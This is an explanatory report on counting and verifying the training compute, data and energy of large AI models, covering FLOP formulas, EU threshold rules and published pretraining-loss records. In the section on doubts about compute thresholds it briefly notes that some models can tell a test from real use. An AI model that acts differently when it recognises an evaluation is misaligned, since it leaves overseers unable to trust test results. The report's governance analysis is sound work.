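# Collecting and verifying the training compute, data and energy use of large AI models

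## The inputs to a large AI model and the reasons for counting them

A large AI model is a computer program that uses billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. The developer finds good values for the weights by processing an enormous quantity of text, images or other data on specialised chips. This process, called training, uses a great deal of computation, electricity and (directly or indirectly) water. The companies that build the most capable models keep records of these inputs but publish few of them, and outsiders can rarely check the published ones.

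Several groups want figures on the compute, data and energy used to train large AI models. European regulators already use training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, to decide which developers carry extra legal duties. Grid operators need to plan for the electricity demand, authors want to know whether a company trained on their books, and forecasters want to know how long the current pace of growth can last.

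### From raw data to a working model

Developers start work on a model by collecting text data from across the internet and other sources. They remove duplicates and filter out some of what they don't want. This filtering can reduce copyright and privacy violations and remove dangerous knowledge, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. Software then splits the text into tokens, pieces about the length of a short word or part of a longer one.

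In pre-training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token, and the training software adjusts the weights slightly after each batch to reduce the model's errors. For leading models, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, usually in large data centres. The resulting model has broad knowledge but is a poor assistant. In post-training, developers improve it by showing it examples of good answers, then using reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. The finished model is then put to use, which is called inference, and each question from a user requires further computation. "Reasoning" models, which write out long intermediate steps before answering, use more computation in both inference and post-training.

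Olmo 3 is a useful example because its developer, the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, published far more about it than most developers do. The technical report, *Olmo 3* (2025), gives the timetable for the larger version, which has 32 billion weights. Pre-training covered 5.5 trillion tokens and ran for about 9.5 days on 512 Nvidia H100 chips, then for 35 days on 1,024 of them. Going from the start of training to a tested reasoning model took about 56 days and would cost $2.75 million at a rental price of $2 per chip per hour. This is a small run, since a leading commercial system costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop from scratch. After the release, the team continued reinforcement learning for another 21 days on 224 chips and released the result as Olmo 3.1. Training inputs are hard to count partly because training has no obvious end point.

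### Units, and three words that people mix up

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication. Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP, while chip speed is a rate, measured in FLOP per second. The two units are easy to confuse because their abbreviations look nearly identical.

A chip-hour is one chip in use for one hour. Olmo 3's pre-training schedule works out at roughly 977,000 chip-hours (512 chips for 9.5 days, plus 1,024 chips for 35 days). *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026), a study of the energy used to build Olmo 3, puts the same pre-training at about 1.05 million. The two figures are within 10% of each other, but both come from the same institute, so neither is an independent check on the other.

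Chips differ in speed, so analysts convert them into a common unit, most often the H100-equivalent. In *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, Josh You of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, counted about 800,000 of Google's TPU chips shipped in the third quarter of 2026 as 2 million H100-equivalents. Another Epoch analysis, covered in Taiwan by 何 (2026) in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, put China's share of the world's AI chips at about 18% by number but only about 10% by computing power, because China relies more on slower chips.

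A megawatt is a rate of electricity use, and a megawatt-hour is an amount. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) calculate in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that a cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts before networking, storage and cooling. Running it for a day takes more than 600 megawatt-hours. Grid planners care most about megawatts because the connection has to carry the peak, while anyone calculating emissions needs megawatt-hours.

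Disclosure, reporting and verification differ in who learns a figure and whether anybody checks it. Disclosure means publishing the figure. Reporting means giving it to an authority, perhaps in confidence. Verification means checking it against evidence that the developer doesn't control, such as a cloud company's invoices or a power meter. A figure that a company publishes or reports can still be mistaken or deliberately false. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, notes that rules in the EU, the US and China include self-reporting by developers, and says that self-reporting doesn't replace outside verification.

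### What each input is good for

| Input | Usual unit | What a monitor could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | FLOP or chip-hours | How large a training run is, and how fast such runs are growing |
| Algorithmic efficiency | Compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance | Whether progress depends on scarce hardware or on better methods |
| Training data | Tokens, plus a record of sources | Whether the developer used copyrighted, private or hazardous material, and where the model's abilities came from |
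| Energy | Megawatts and megawatt-hours | The load on the grid, the emissions, and whether a compute claim is physically plausible |
| Water | Litres | The demand from cooling and power generation |

Compute is a measure of the scale of AI development and how fast it is growing. In *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, Luke Emberson calculated for Epoch AI that the world's total stock of AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. That figure covers the whole industry and doesn't show how much of the capacity any one developer uses for any one model.

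Data records can help answer legal and privacy questions that a count of compute can't, and what they show about the origin of a model's abilities may matter as much. A model trained on the questions in a test will score well on it without being any more capable. Abilities can also come from distillation, in which a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Some researchers have produced highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The student's final training would add very little to a count of FLOP, but a record of where its data came from would immediately reveal the distillation.

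Energy use matters for grids and the climate, and it also provides a check on a developer's claims about compute. Chips draw power when they calculate, so chip-hours and electricity use should roughly agree. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the technical report from the Swiss team that built the Apertus models, multiplies about 2 million logged chip-hours by an assumed 560 watts per chip to get 1.1 gigawatt-hours. An inspector could reverse the calculation and use a meter reading to estimate chip-hours, but the result would only be an upper limit because a power meter can't show what the chips were calculating.

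Water use is a much weaker check. Morrison and colleagues point out that two data centres doing identical work can have very different water footprints, depending on how they cool the chips and where the electricity comes from. The researchers used a closed-loop cooling system, so they attributed all the operational water use to the power plants.

### Compute or know-how?

One of the better arguments for making developers publish their compute rests on efficiency. *AI leaders say they want transparency* (Ritchie, Ortiz-Ospina and Bachler, 2026), an article for the statistics site Our World in Data, attributes recent AI progress to two sources. Developers have used far more compute, and they have found better ways to design and train models, which the article calls know-how. These two sources of progress face different limits.

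More compute requires more chips, which come from a very small number of advanced factories, and more electricity than some local grids can supply. New factories, power plants and grid connections take years to build. Governments can restrict chip exports, and neighbours can oppose a data centre. If most progress has come from compute, these constraints could eventually slow it, and the more dramatic forecasts look less likely. Know-how isn't limited in the same way. If it accounts for most progress, capabilities could keep rising sharply and leave governments little time to react.

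The article compares this to the Industrial Revolution. To judge how far growth could go, someone living through it would have had to know whether it came from more people working longer hours, which has a hard limit, or from machines that let each worker make more. Answering the equivalent question for AI requires the training compute of each leading model, which developers mostly don't disclose. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, adds that the companies already have these figures and could release them the same day.

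The argument seems right as far as it goes, but chips and know-how are not fully separate, because it takes chips to discover know-how. Researchers with more compute can run more experiments. Morrison and colleagues found that 82% of the chip-hours behind the Allen Institute's Olmo 3, excluding synthetic data generation, went to tests, failed runs and other development work. A shortage of chips could therefore slow the growth of know-how too. To find out whether it does, an analyst would need to know how much compute each company uses for research, as well as how much went into each released model.

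### Why compute gets most of the attention

Compute is the input that most interests people who want to govern AI. Sastry and colleagues, a group from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and several universities, gave the standard explanation, which is based on four properties of compute.

- **Detectable.** A big training run needs thousands of chips in a building with heavy power and cooling equipment, and that is hard to hide.
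- **Excludable.** Whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it. Data and algorithms are different: once somebody publishes them, anyone can copy them at almost no cost. (The US government tried to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed.)
- **Quantifiable.** An inspector can count chips and look up or measure their speed, memory and bandwidth. Nobody can do the same for the talent of a research team.
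- **Made by a concentrated supply chain.** One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds.

The concentration of chip production makes monitoring easier. Nearly all advanced AI chips still went through packaging plants in Taiwan in 2026, so Epoch AI could use customs records to estimate which countries were getting them, as 何 reports. The chips' high price also helps. They cost tens of thousands of dollars each and demand exceeds supply, according to Epoch AI's *Topic Overview* (2026), so buyers and sellers both take large purchases seriously.

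The four properties belong to hardware, though, and may not hold for training. Finding a data centre doesn't reveal which models are inside it, or whether it is doing AI work. Counting chips is simple, but Sastry and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that methods for measuring a model's training compute are "not yet fully standardized". Compute may also be getting harder to detect, because developers have become better at spreading training over several sites. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that many projects now depend less on large central facilities.

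Another reason to monitor development is that finished models are hard to control. A finished model can run on relatively few chips, and once thieves steal the weights or a developer posts them online, a regulator has little hope of finding every copy. Sastry and colleagues therefore argue that rules on how people use AI need support from rules on how companies build it. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) argues that, short of switching the chips off, almost any agreement to slow AI development needs audited records of how companies use their compute, because the obvious way to cheat is to do the forbidden work on unmonitored chips.

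### The main doubt

People worry about what AI models can do and what others do with them, and inputs such as training compute are at best a rough guide to either. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes the researcher Sara Hooker's objection that "the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and rapidly changing".

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) lists three objections to compute thresholds that are hard to dismiss. Models for different media, such as text and images, use vastly different amounts of compute. Better algorithms keep lowering the compute needed for a given ability, so any fixed threshold becomes outdated. Training compute also doesn't measure how widely people adopt a model. *Beyond Training* (2026) adds that a developer can get more out of a model at inference by letting it compute for longer on each question. None of the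 threshold rules in that survey attaches a duty to doing so.

Compute is still worth counting, partly because a developer can estimate it before a training run starts, when no model exists to test. The companies that operate the data centres may also be able to confirm the figure. The *California Report* counts this as an advantage of compute, though it advises against using compute alone. Measures of capability come later and are easier to dispute, because some models can now tell a test from real use and others have already seen the test questions. Records of how people use a model after release could be a much better guide to risk, but they may be difficult to collect, as *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) observes.

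Inputs are worth counting even if compute is a poor measure of danger, because the figure is available early and someone other than the developer can check it. But people have to agree on what to count. The final training runs for the Olmo 3 family took about 1.49 million chip-hours, and the total with development work was 8.34 million. Without an agreed definition, a company could accurately report either number.

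## How training compute is calculated

Developers and outside analysts estimate the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) in a training run, either from the design of the model and the amount of data, or from the number of chips and how long they ran. Both methods involve multiplying a few numbers. The totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten. The most important one in law is 10^25 (a 1 followed by 25 zeros), because the EU presumes that a model trained with more FLOP than that has "high-impact capabilities" and gives its developer extra duties.

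### Counting from the model's design

The architecture-based estimate is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

"Parameters" is another name for a model's weights. The 6 is the number of operations that training requires per parameter for each token. In the forward pass, the chip multiplies an incoming number by the parameter and adds the result to a running total, which takes two operations. The training software then works backwards through the layers to correct the error in the model's prediction. For each parameter, it calculates how changing the parameter would affect the error, and also how changing the incoming number would affect it, which it needs to know to correct the previous layer. Each calculation takes one multiplication and one addition, so the backward pass takes four operations and the total is six.

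Developers sometimes freeze part of a model and train only the rest. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) points out that each frozen parameter then requires four operations instead of six, because the software skips the correction to it but still has to pass the error back through it.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, from 2024, is a good model to practise on, because few developers of later frontier models have published every figure. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical paper, gives 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion training tokens:

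6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

This matches the total Meta reports, but it is slightly too low because the formula leaves out attention, the part of the model that relates each token to the others in the same text. Attention takes more compute as texts get longer. Erben and colleagues did a detailed calculation that included the roughly 5% of training that used very long texts, and got 4.06 × 10^25, about 7% more.

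### Counting from the chips

The hardware-based estimate is:

training compute = chips × seconds × peak FLOP per second × utilisation

Peak speed comes from the chip's data sheet. For the H100, NVIDIA lists 989 trillion operations per second in the 16-bit number format that Meta used. Training runs are well below this speed because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for an earlier step to finish. Utilisation, the share of peak speed that a run achieves, is typically between 20% and 60% for language models. Meta reported 380 to 430 trillion operations per second per chip, or 38% to 43% of the peak, depending on the stage of training.

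The other figure needed is chip time. Meta's model card (a short fact sheet released with a model), reproduced on Microsoft Azure's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B* page, gives 30.84 million H100 hours for the 405B model. That is about 78 days on 16,384 chips, or 1.11 × 10^11 chip-seconds. At 400 trillion operations per second:

1.11 × 10^11 × 4.0 × 10^14 ≈ 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP

The chips therefore seem to have done 17% more computation than the architecture-based formula predicts. Attention explains a good part of the gap. NVIDIA counts 2.17 × 10^16 FLOP for each sequence of 8,192 tokens, including attention, or 4.1 × 10^25 for the whole run. Erben and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning probably added about 1%. Hardware failures seem to explain little of the rest, since they estimate that these lowered utilisation by only about 1%, even though Meta recorded 148 interruptions from faulty GPUs alone.

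The remaining discrepancy of 5% to 7% is easy to explain. The model card covers all the GPU time "required for training", while the utilisation figures describe particular configurations of the cluster. If the average speed over all those hours was 380 trillion instead of 400 trillion, the hardware-based estimate falls to 4.2 × 10^25 and most of the discrepancy disappears.

The two methods don't always agree this closely. Across 23 models whose developers had disclosed enough to use both, the estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. Erben and colleagues would require developers to report both estimates and take an average. (The body of their report recommends the geometric mean and the annex the harmonic mean. For Llama, both come to 4.1 × 10^25.) If a regulator can have only one estimate, they prefer the hardware-based one, because a developer can provide it without revealing the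 model's design. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, accepts both methods in its brief *Measuring Training Compute*, but calls the architecture-based one more precise and often preferable.

### Models that use only some of their parameters

Llama 3.1 405B is a dense model, meaning that every token passes through every parameter. Many newer models are mixtures of experts. They contain a large number of smaller networks, the "experts", and send each token through only a few of them. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for any one token, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). It trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The choice of parameter count makes an enormous difference:

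- 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP
- 6 × 671 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP

The smaller figure is right, because idle parameters do no multiplying and shouldn't be counted. The chip records also rule out the larger figure. DeepSeek reported using 2.664 million chip-hours for pre-training on H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections but about the same calculating speed. Each chip would have had to run at 6,200 trillion operations per second to perform 6.0 × 10^25 operations in that time. The H100's peak is 1,979 trillion, even in the faster 8-bit format that DeepSeek used for much of the work. The smaller figure requires 343 trillion, which is plausible.

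Analysts were still using this convention in 2026. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, puts the training compute of the mixture-of-experts model Trinity Large at 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, counting only the 13 billion active parameters out of 400 billion. Applying the factor of six to such a model's total parameter count overestimates its training compute, in this case by a factor of about 30.

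### What belongs in the total

Both formulas work for a single training run, but a modern model is the product of many kinds of computation, and someone has to decide which to count. Three documents give detailed rules for this. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) aren't binding, but the Commission says it will base enforcement on them. Erben and colleagues wrote their report as outside experts for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, and it doesn't represent the Commission's position. The Frontier Model Forum brief presents the industry's view of how regulators should count, and most of its rules reduce either the compute that developers declare or the amount they have to report.

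The European Commission's broad principle is that developers should count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, apart from a list of exceptions. Erben and colleagues use a narrower test, which counts a computation if it directly updates the final model's parameters or creates training inputs that depend on that model's current state.

| Compute spent on | European Commission | Erben and colleagues | Frontier Model Forum |
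|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts generated during reinforcement learning | Counts them, if its rule on private synthetic data applies | Count them | No specific rule |
| Generating other synthetic data | Counts it if the data are private, including discarded samples | Leave it out if other models could reuse the data | No specific rule |
| Training the teacher in distillation | Leaves it out | Leave it out | No specific rule |
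| Failed experiments and discarded branches | Leaves them out | Leave them out | Leaves them out |
| Models merged into one | Adds the compute of all of them | Count any shared base once, then add the rest | Counts everything if the developer then trains them together |
| Operations in low-precision formats | Counts them equally | Count them equally | Counts them equally |

Reinforcement learning is the biggest complication. The model has to write many attempts at each problem for a scoring program to rate. Writing a token requires only a forward pass, at two operations per parameter, but a developer may generate far more text than it trains on. In the European Commission's example, a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 should count the compute used to generate all 100. If the samples are equally long and the model being trained writes them, generating them takes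 200 operations per parameter for each token of a sample's length, and training on the best 10 takes 60. A developer that counted only the training would report less than a quarter of the total compute.

The imbalance can be far greater in game-playing systems. According to Erben and colleagues, AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself, used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to generate each move and 10^11 FLOP to train on it. A count that left out self-play would miss more than 99% of the total.

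The rules differ most on synthetic data, meaning training text that another model wrote. The European Commission exempts synthetic data that anyone can access, because developers may be unable to tell it from other public text. It seems a developer could therefore lower its declared total by publishing the data it had generated. Erben and colleagues would leave out all reusable synthetic data, partly so that companies that generate it themselves don't look worse than companies that buy it. This is fair between companies, but they acknowledge that it conflicts with recital 111 of the AI Act, which includes synthetic data generation in cumulative compute.

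For distillation, Erben and colleagues count the compute used to run the teacher model when it supplies detailed training signals to the student, but not the compute used to train the teacher. They argue that nobody can say how much of the teacher's training contributed to the student's abilities. The omitted compute can be large. According to Epoch AI, DistilBERT, an early distilled language model, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities and needed only 3% of the compute that went into the teacher.

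All three rulebooks leave out failed experiments, on the grounds that researchers learn from experiments but the experiments don't contribute directly to the finished model. DeepSeek also left prior research and experiments out of its total of 2.788 million chip-hours. The same convention would leave out most of Olmo 3's chip-hours.

Methods differ on how to count the compute of merged models. Suppose a developer combines ten models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP, into one mixture of experts. The European Commission would add them up, giving 10^26 FLOP. Erben and colleagues would count only the largest, 10^25 FLOP, because they doubt that such a combination gains much ability. They concede that developers could use this rule to hide compute, though they had seen no evidence of it.

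### Modifying somebody else's model

Any later training by the original developer counts as part of the same model's lifecycle. If another company modifies the model using more than a third of the original training compute, the European Commission normally treats that company as the provider of a new model, with its own legal duties. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. If the company doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the cutoff is instead a third of the relevant legal threshold, or 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP for other general-purpose models.

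One case suggests that the one-third threshold may be too high for reinforcement learning. DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1-Zero with reinforcement learning that used about a fifth of the base model's pre-training compute. Epoch AI reports that the model's score on a difficult school mathematics competition rose from 10% to 71% during that training. An outside company doing the same work would have stayed under the threshold. The European Commission expected few modifications to meet the threshold at first, and it treats the fraction as only an indication. The underlying test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

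### One model on both sides of a threshold

The European Commission also uses a lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, to help decide whether a model is general-purpose. Its annex justifies the figure with eight unnamed examples. One of them, "Model H", is a language model with 1 billion parameters that took 370,000 H100 hours to train. At an assumed utilisation of 50%, the hardware-based formula gives 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP, well above the threshold.

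The description appears to fit Meta's Llama 3.2 1B. *UberWeb* lists that model at 9 trillion tokens and, with the architecture-based formula, puts its training compute at 5.4 × 10^22 FLOP, well below the threshold. The two estimates differ by a factor of 12, and if the lower one covered all the computation, the chips would have run at about 4% of their peak speed. Distillation is a more likely explanation, because Meta trained its small 3.2 models partly on the outputs of larger ones, and running the larger models takes chip time that the architecture-based formula doesn't cover. The assumed 50% may also be too high. For models below the systemic-risk level, the European Commission counts only compute that directly contributes to updating the parameters, so its example may overstate the compute that counts under its rules.

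The same thing can happen at 10^25. Suppose a developer trains a dense model with 100 billion parameters on 14 trillion tokens. It then spends a fifth as much compute on reinforcement learning, as DeepSeek did, and a quarter as much on generating private synthetic data. The quarter is Epoch AI's estimate for Microsoft's phi-4, a model known for its heavy use of synthetic data. The developer also distills some ability from a teacher the size of Llama 3.1 405B.

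| What the developer counts | Total FLOP | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training only | 8.4 × 10^24 | No |
| Pre-training and reinforcement learning | 1.01 × 10^25 | Yes, just |
| Pre-training and synthetic data | 1.05 × 10^25 | Yes |
| Pre-training, reinforcement learning and synthetic data | 1.22 × 10^25 | Yes |
| All of these and the teacher's training | 5.0 × 10^25 | Yes |

Under the Commission's rules the total would be 1.22 × 10^25, or 1.01 × 10^25 if the developer published its synthetic data. Erben and colleagues would also let developers skip detailed tracking of techniques that together make up less than 20% of the total, unless the regulator asks for it. Reinforcement learning makes up 17% of the 1.01 × 10^25, so under that rule the developer might report only the pre-training compute and stay below the threshold.

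Measurement error also makes it harder to tell whether a model exceeds the threshold. The European Commission accepts estimates accurate to within 30%, so a developer could honestly report 8 × 10^24 for a model that used slightly more than 10^25. The Frontier Model Forum is stricter about simplified arithmetic and allows approximations only if together they change the total by less than 5%. The simple formula doesn't quite meet that standard for Llama 3.1 405B, because leaving out attention lowers the total by about 7%.

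The choice of counting convention matters little for a model far from a threshold. Llama 3.1 405B falls between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP under every convention here, and DeepSeek-V3, at 3.3 × 10^24, is below 10^25 by a factor of three. Erben and colleagues similarly defend rough estimates because legal thresholds are set in steps of ten. But a developer can choose the size of its run with the threshold in mind, and regulators will especially want to check models that land just below it.

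### What the usual sum misses

The simplest rule is to count only pre-training and post-training compute, as the Biden administration's now-defunct executive order on AI did. Epoch AI and policy staff from Google DeepMind argued in 2025 that this sum covers a shrinking share of the compute that makes models capable. When the EU drafted the AI Act, pre-training made up 90% to 99% of all training compute. Since then, developers have come to depend on distillation, synthetic data and reward models, which are separate models trained to score attempts in reinforcement learning. To build a reward model, a company may have to generate millions of answers and then train on them. Some developers also use models to filter their data or, as the Chinese developer of Kimi K2 did, to build practice environments with tools and tasks.

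The EU's rules count the compute used to generate private synthetic data, but the European Commission explicitly exempts the training of reward models and teacher models. Epoch AI's estimates, which outsiders rely on, also omit this training, since they count only pre-training and post-training compute.

It is hard to say how large the gap is for a leading model. The article's main figure, 25% for phi-4, comes from what it calls a relatively extreme case. Google also has an interest in the answer, as a developer subject to these rules, and the article suggests regulating applications or whole organisations as possible alternatives. Even so, the direction of the argument is convincing. The article also argues that a FLOP of reasoning training can add far more ability than a FLOP of pre-training, so a plain sum would mislead even if it were complete.

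### Is one FLOP the same as another?

Chips can store a number in 32, 16 or 8 bits, and halving the number of bits typically doubles how fast they calculate. Since all three rulebooks count every operation equally, a developer that moves from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic can record up to twice as many FLOP on the same chips in the same time. Erben and colleagues defend equal counting by arguing that, for the same number of operations, a model trained in 32 bits is only marginally better than one trained in 16. The main practical danger is using the peak speed for the wrong number format. For example, applying the H100's 8-bit peak to Meta's 16-bit utilisation would double the compute estimate.

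Counting all operations equally, whatever their precision, is harder to defend when precision is very low. An experimental design called BitNet stores each weight in a single bit and replaces most multiplications with much simpler operations. Erben and colleagues suggest that the 6 in the formula could fall to about 0.16 for such a model. A BitNet version of Llama 3.1 405B would then come to 10^24 FLOP instead of 3.8 × 10^25, which would put it below the EU's threshold. But they derive the 0.16 from energy savings, not from a count of operations, which is hard to reconcile with their own rule that precision shouldn't matter.

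Peak FLOP per second is a tolerable guide to useful work on GPUs and similar processors, which have run most AI training, but it is less reliable for newer designs. Groq's chips keep their memory on the processor, so they avoid some of the waiting for data that slows GPUs. FuriosaAI's chips work on larger blocks of data at a time, so they can reuse each number more often after fetching it. Two chips with the same peak speed can therefore do very different amounts of work in an hour, and changing the software or how an operator connects the chips can raise output without changing the peak.

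This is a serious problem for anyone who converts a mixed stock of chips into H100-equivalents by comparing data sheets. It matters less when estimating a particular model's training compute, because the number of multiplications depends mostly on the model and the data rather than the chip. For a run on unfamiliar hardware, a regulator would do better to start from the architecture-based estimate and use chip-hours only once somebody has measured how fast those chips train models.

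## How much capability a unit of compute buys

Two models can use the same number of FLOP in training and differ enormously in ability, because developers keep finding ways to get more out of each operation. Algorithmic efficiency measures this progress. It rises when a developer needs less compute than before to reach a given level of performance, whether through a better model design, cleaner data or a better balance between the size of the model and the amount of text it reads. To put old and new models on one scale, researchers multiply the physical compute by an efficiency multiplier, measured against some starting year:

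effective compute = physical compute × efficiency multiplier

If efficiency triples every year, it is 9 times higher after two years. Performance that needed 10^26 FLOP at the start then needs 10^26 ÷ 9, or about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. A developer that still uses 10^26 FLOP gets the performance that would have needed 9 × 10^26 FLOP with the old methods.

To find the multiplier, researchers train a series of models with the old methods at increasing sizes and fit a curve to the results. They use the curve to work out how much compute the old methods would have needed to match a new model, then divide that by the compute the new model used.

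### How fast efficiency is rising

Tripling is close to the best-known estimate. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, compared models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every 8 months. Their 95% confidence interval ran from 5 to 14 months, which makes a large difference after only two years:

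| Compute needed halves every | Efficiency gain per year | What a 10^26 FLOP result needs two years later |
|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 1.8-fold | 3.0 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 8 months | 2.8-fold | 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 5 months | 5.3-fold | 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP |

The estimate also predates reasoning models and covers only text prediction. Newer evidence tends to come as single comparisons. One of the most striking is in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), in which the AI company Magic matched DeepSeek V4 Pro Base, a Chinese model that anyone can download, using about a fiftieth of the FLOP. Magic says its training run used around half as much compute as OpenAI's GPT-3 from 2020, which works out to roughly 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP, and cost about $0.5 million. It then trained a model with ten times as much compute, for about $4 million, and beat every open base model at predicting text.

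The factor of 50 compares one company's methods with another's, and Magic built up its advantage over a period it doesn't specify, so the factor isn't a yearly rate. Developers also often train a small model on more text than is efficient for training, because a small model is cheaper to run afterwards. Comparing only training FLOP makes those developers look worse than they are.

### Pretraining loss

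Developers rarely publish the experiments behind an efficiency multiplier, but in late 2026 two developers published a related figure, pretraining loss, which measures how badly a pre-trained model predicts text it hasn't seen. Raschka (2026) explains the calculation in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. The evaluator takes the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, then averages the results. A token given a 50% chance adds 0.69 to the sum, one given 10% adds 2.30, and one given 100% adds nothing. Other names for this average are cross-entropy loss and log-perplexity.

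On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's loss record in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He proposed that developers compare their losses and base shared safety standards on them. Publishing the record gave competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but Pachocki considered shared standards more urgent.

The earliest losses on record are about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra reached 0.761 and an unreleased model 0.732, the Chinese technology site 机器之心 reports in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). By Raschka's formula, the typical (geometric mean) probability that the model gives the right token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Pachocki links a loss of about 0.76 to the first groundbreaking results in mathematics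 and expects more transformative abilities at 0.68 to 0.70.

Most of the fall in loss is recent. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham analysed the data for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026). They fitted two straight lines to the record and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times faster. That ratio is considerably uncertain, and Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) gives METR's range as four to ten times. If the faster rate continued, the loss of OpenAI's models would fall from 0.732 to 0.70 in about two and a half months.

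This doesn't mean that algorithmic efficiency is rising seven times faster, because loss also falls when a developer uses more compute, and OpenAI didn't publish the compute behind each model. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis, which would let outsiders separate the effect of better algorithms from that of more compute. The acceleration is still surprising, because each further reduction in loss normally takes a larger multiple of compute than the one before, so the curve should flatten.

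The choice of test text may explain some of it. OpenAI measured loss on a fixed sample of its own code, so a model trained on more code would probably score better even if it had improved at little else. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact. OpenAI acknowledges that the sample is small, and it changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which can shift the score. Mowshowitz doubts that an artefact explains the shape of the curve.

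Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, responded on 4 December with its own curve, which its chief science officer published in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Claude 1 had a loss of 0.313 in March 2023, Mythos Preview had 0.250 in April 2026, and the company's strongest internal model had 0.225 that November, as 机器之心 reports. These losses are far lower than OpenAI's only because each company tests on its own code. Outsiders can compare the curves' slopes but not their levels, as oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) explains.

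Those three points imply that Anthropic's loss fell by about 0.020 a year up to April 2026 and 0.043 a year after it, roughly twice as fast. Even that speedup may be overstated, because the last point is a model that Anthropic hadn't yet released. Both companies sped up in 2026, but the sevenfold figure applies only to OpenAI.

### When loss and capability disagree

Loss tracks ability roughly over long periods, but the two can improve at different times, so loss is not an ideal measure to report. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its capabilities index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, yet OpenAI's loss hardly changed in those years. Mowshowitz sees little difference in pre-training between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and concludes that OpenAI's progress in between came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning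 models. In 2026 loss fell, but Radar Digital notes that capability scores didn't speed up to match.

Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but gives three drawbacks of using it as a limit, meaning a level that companies promise not to go below until they can understand and monitor their models better. The most serious is that loss takes no account of reinforcement learning. Kaplan's evidence is a set of models with similar losses and very different scores on AECI, Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. 机器之心 gives the figures:

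| Model | Pretraining loss (each company's own test) | Capability score (AECI) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

OpenAI gained 15.5 points between GPT-4o and o1 with no change in loss. For comparison, Anthropic gained 9.5 points between Fable 5 and Fable 5.2, its strongest public model at the end of 2026. A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was much more capable. The scores aren't perfectly comparable across companies, because Anthropic tested Claude in its best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public one. That can't explain the differences among OpenAI's own models.

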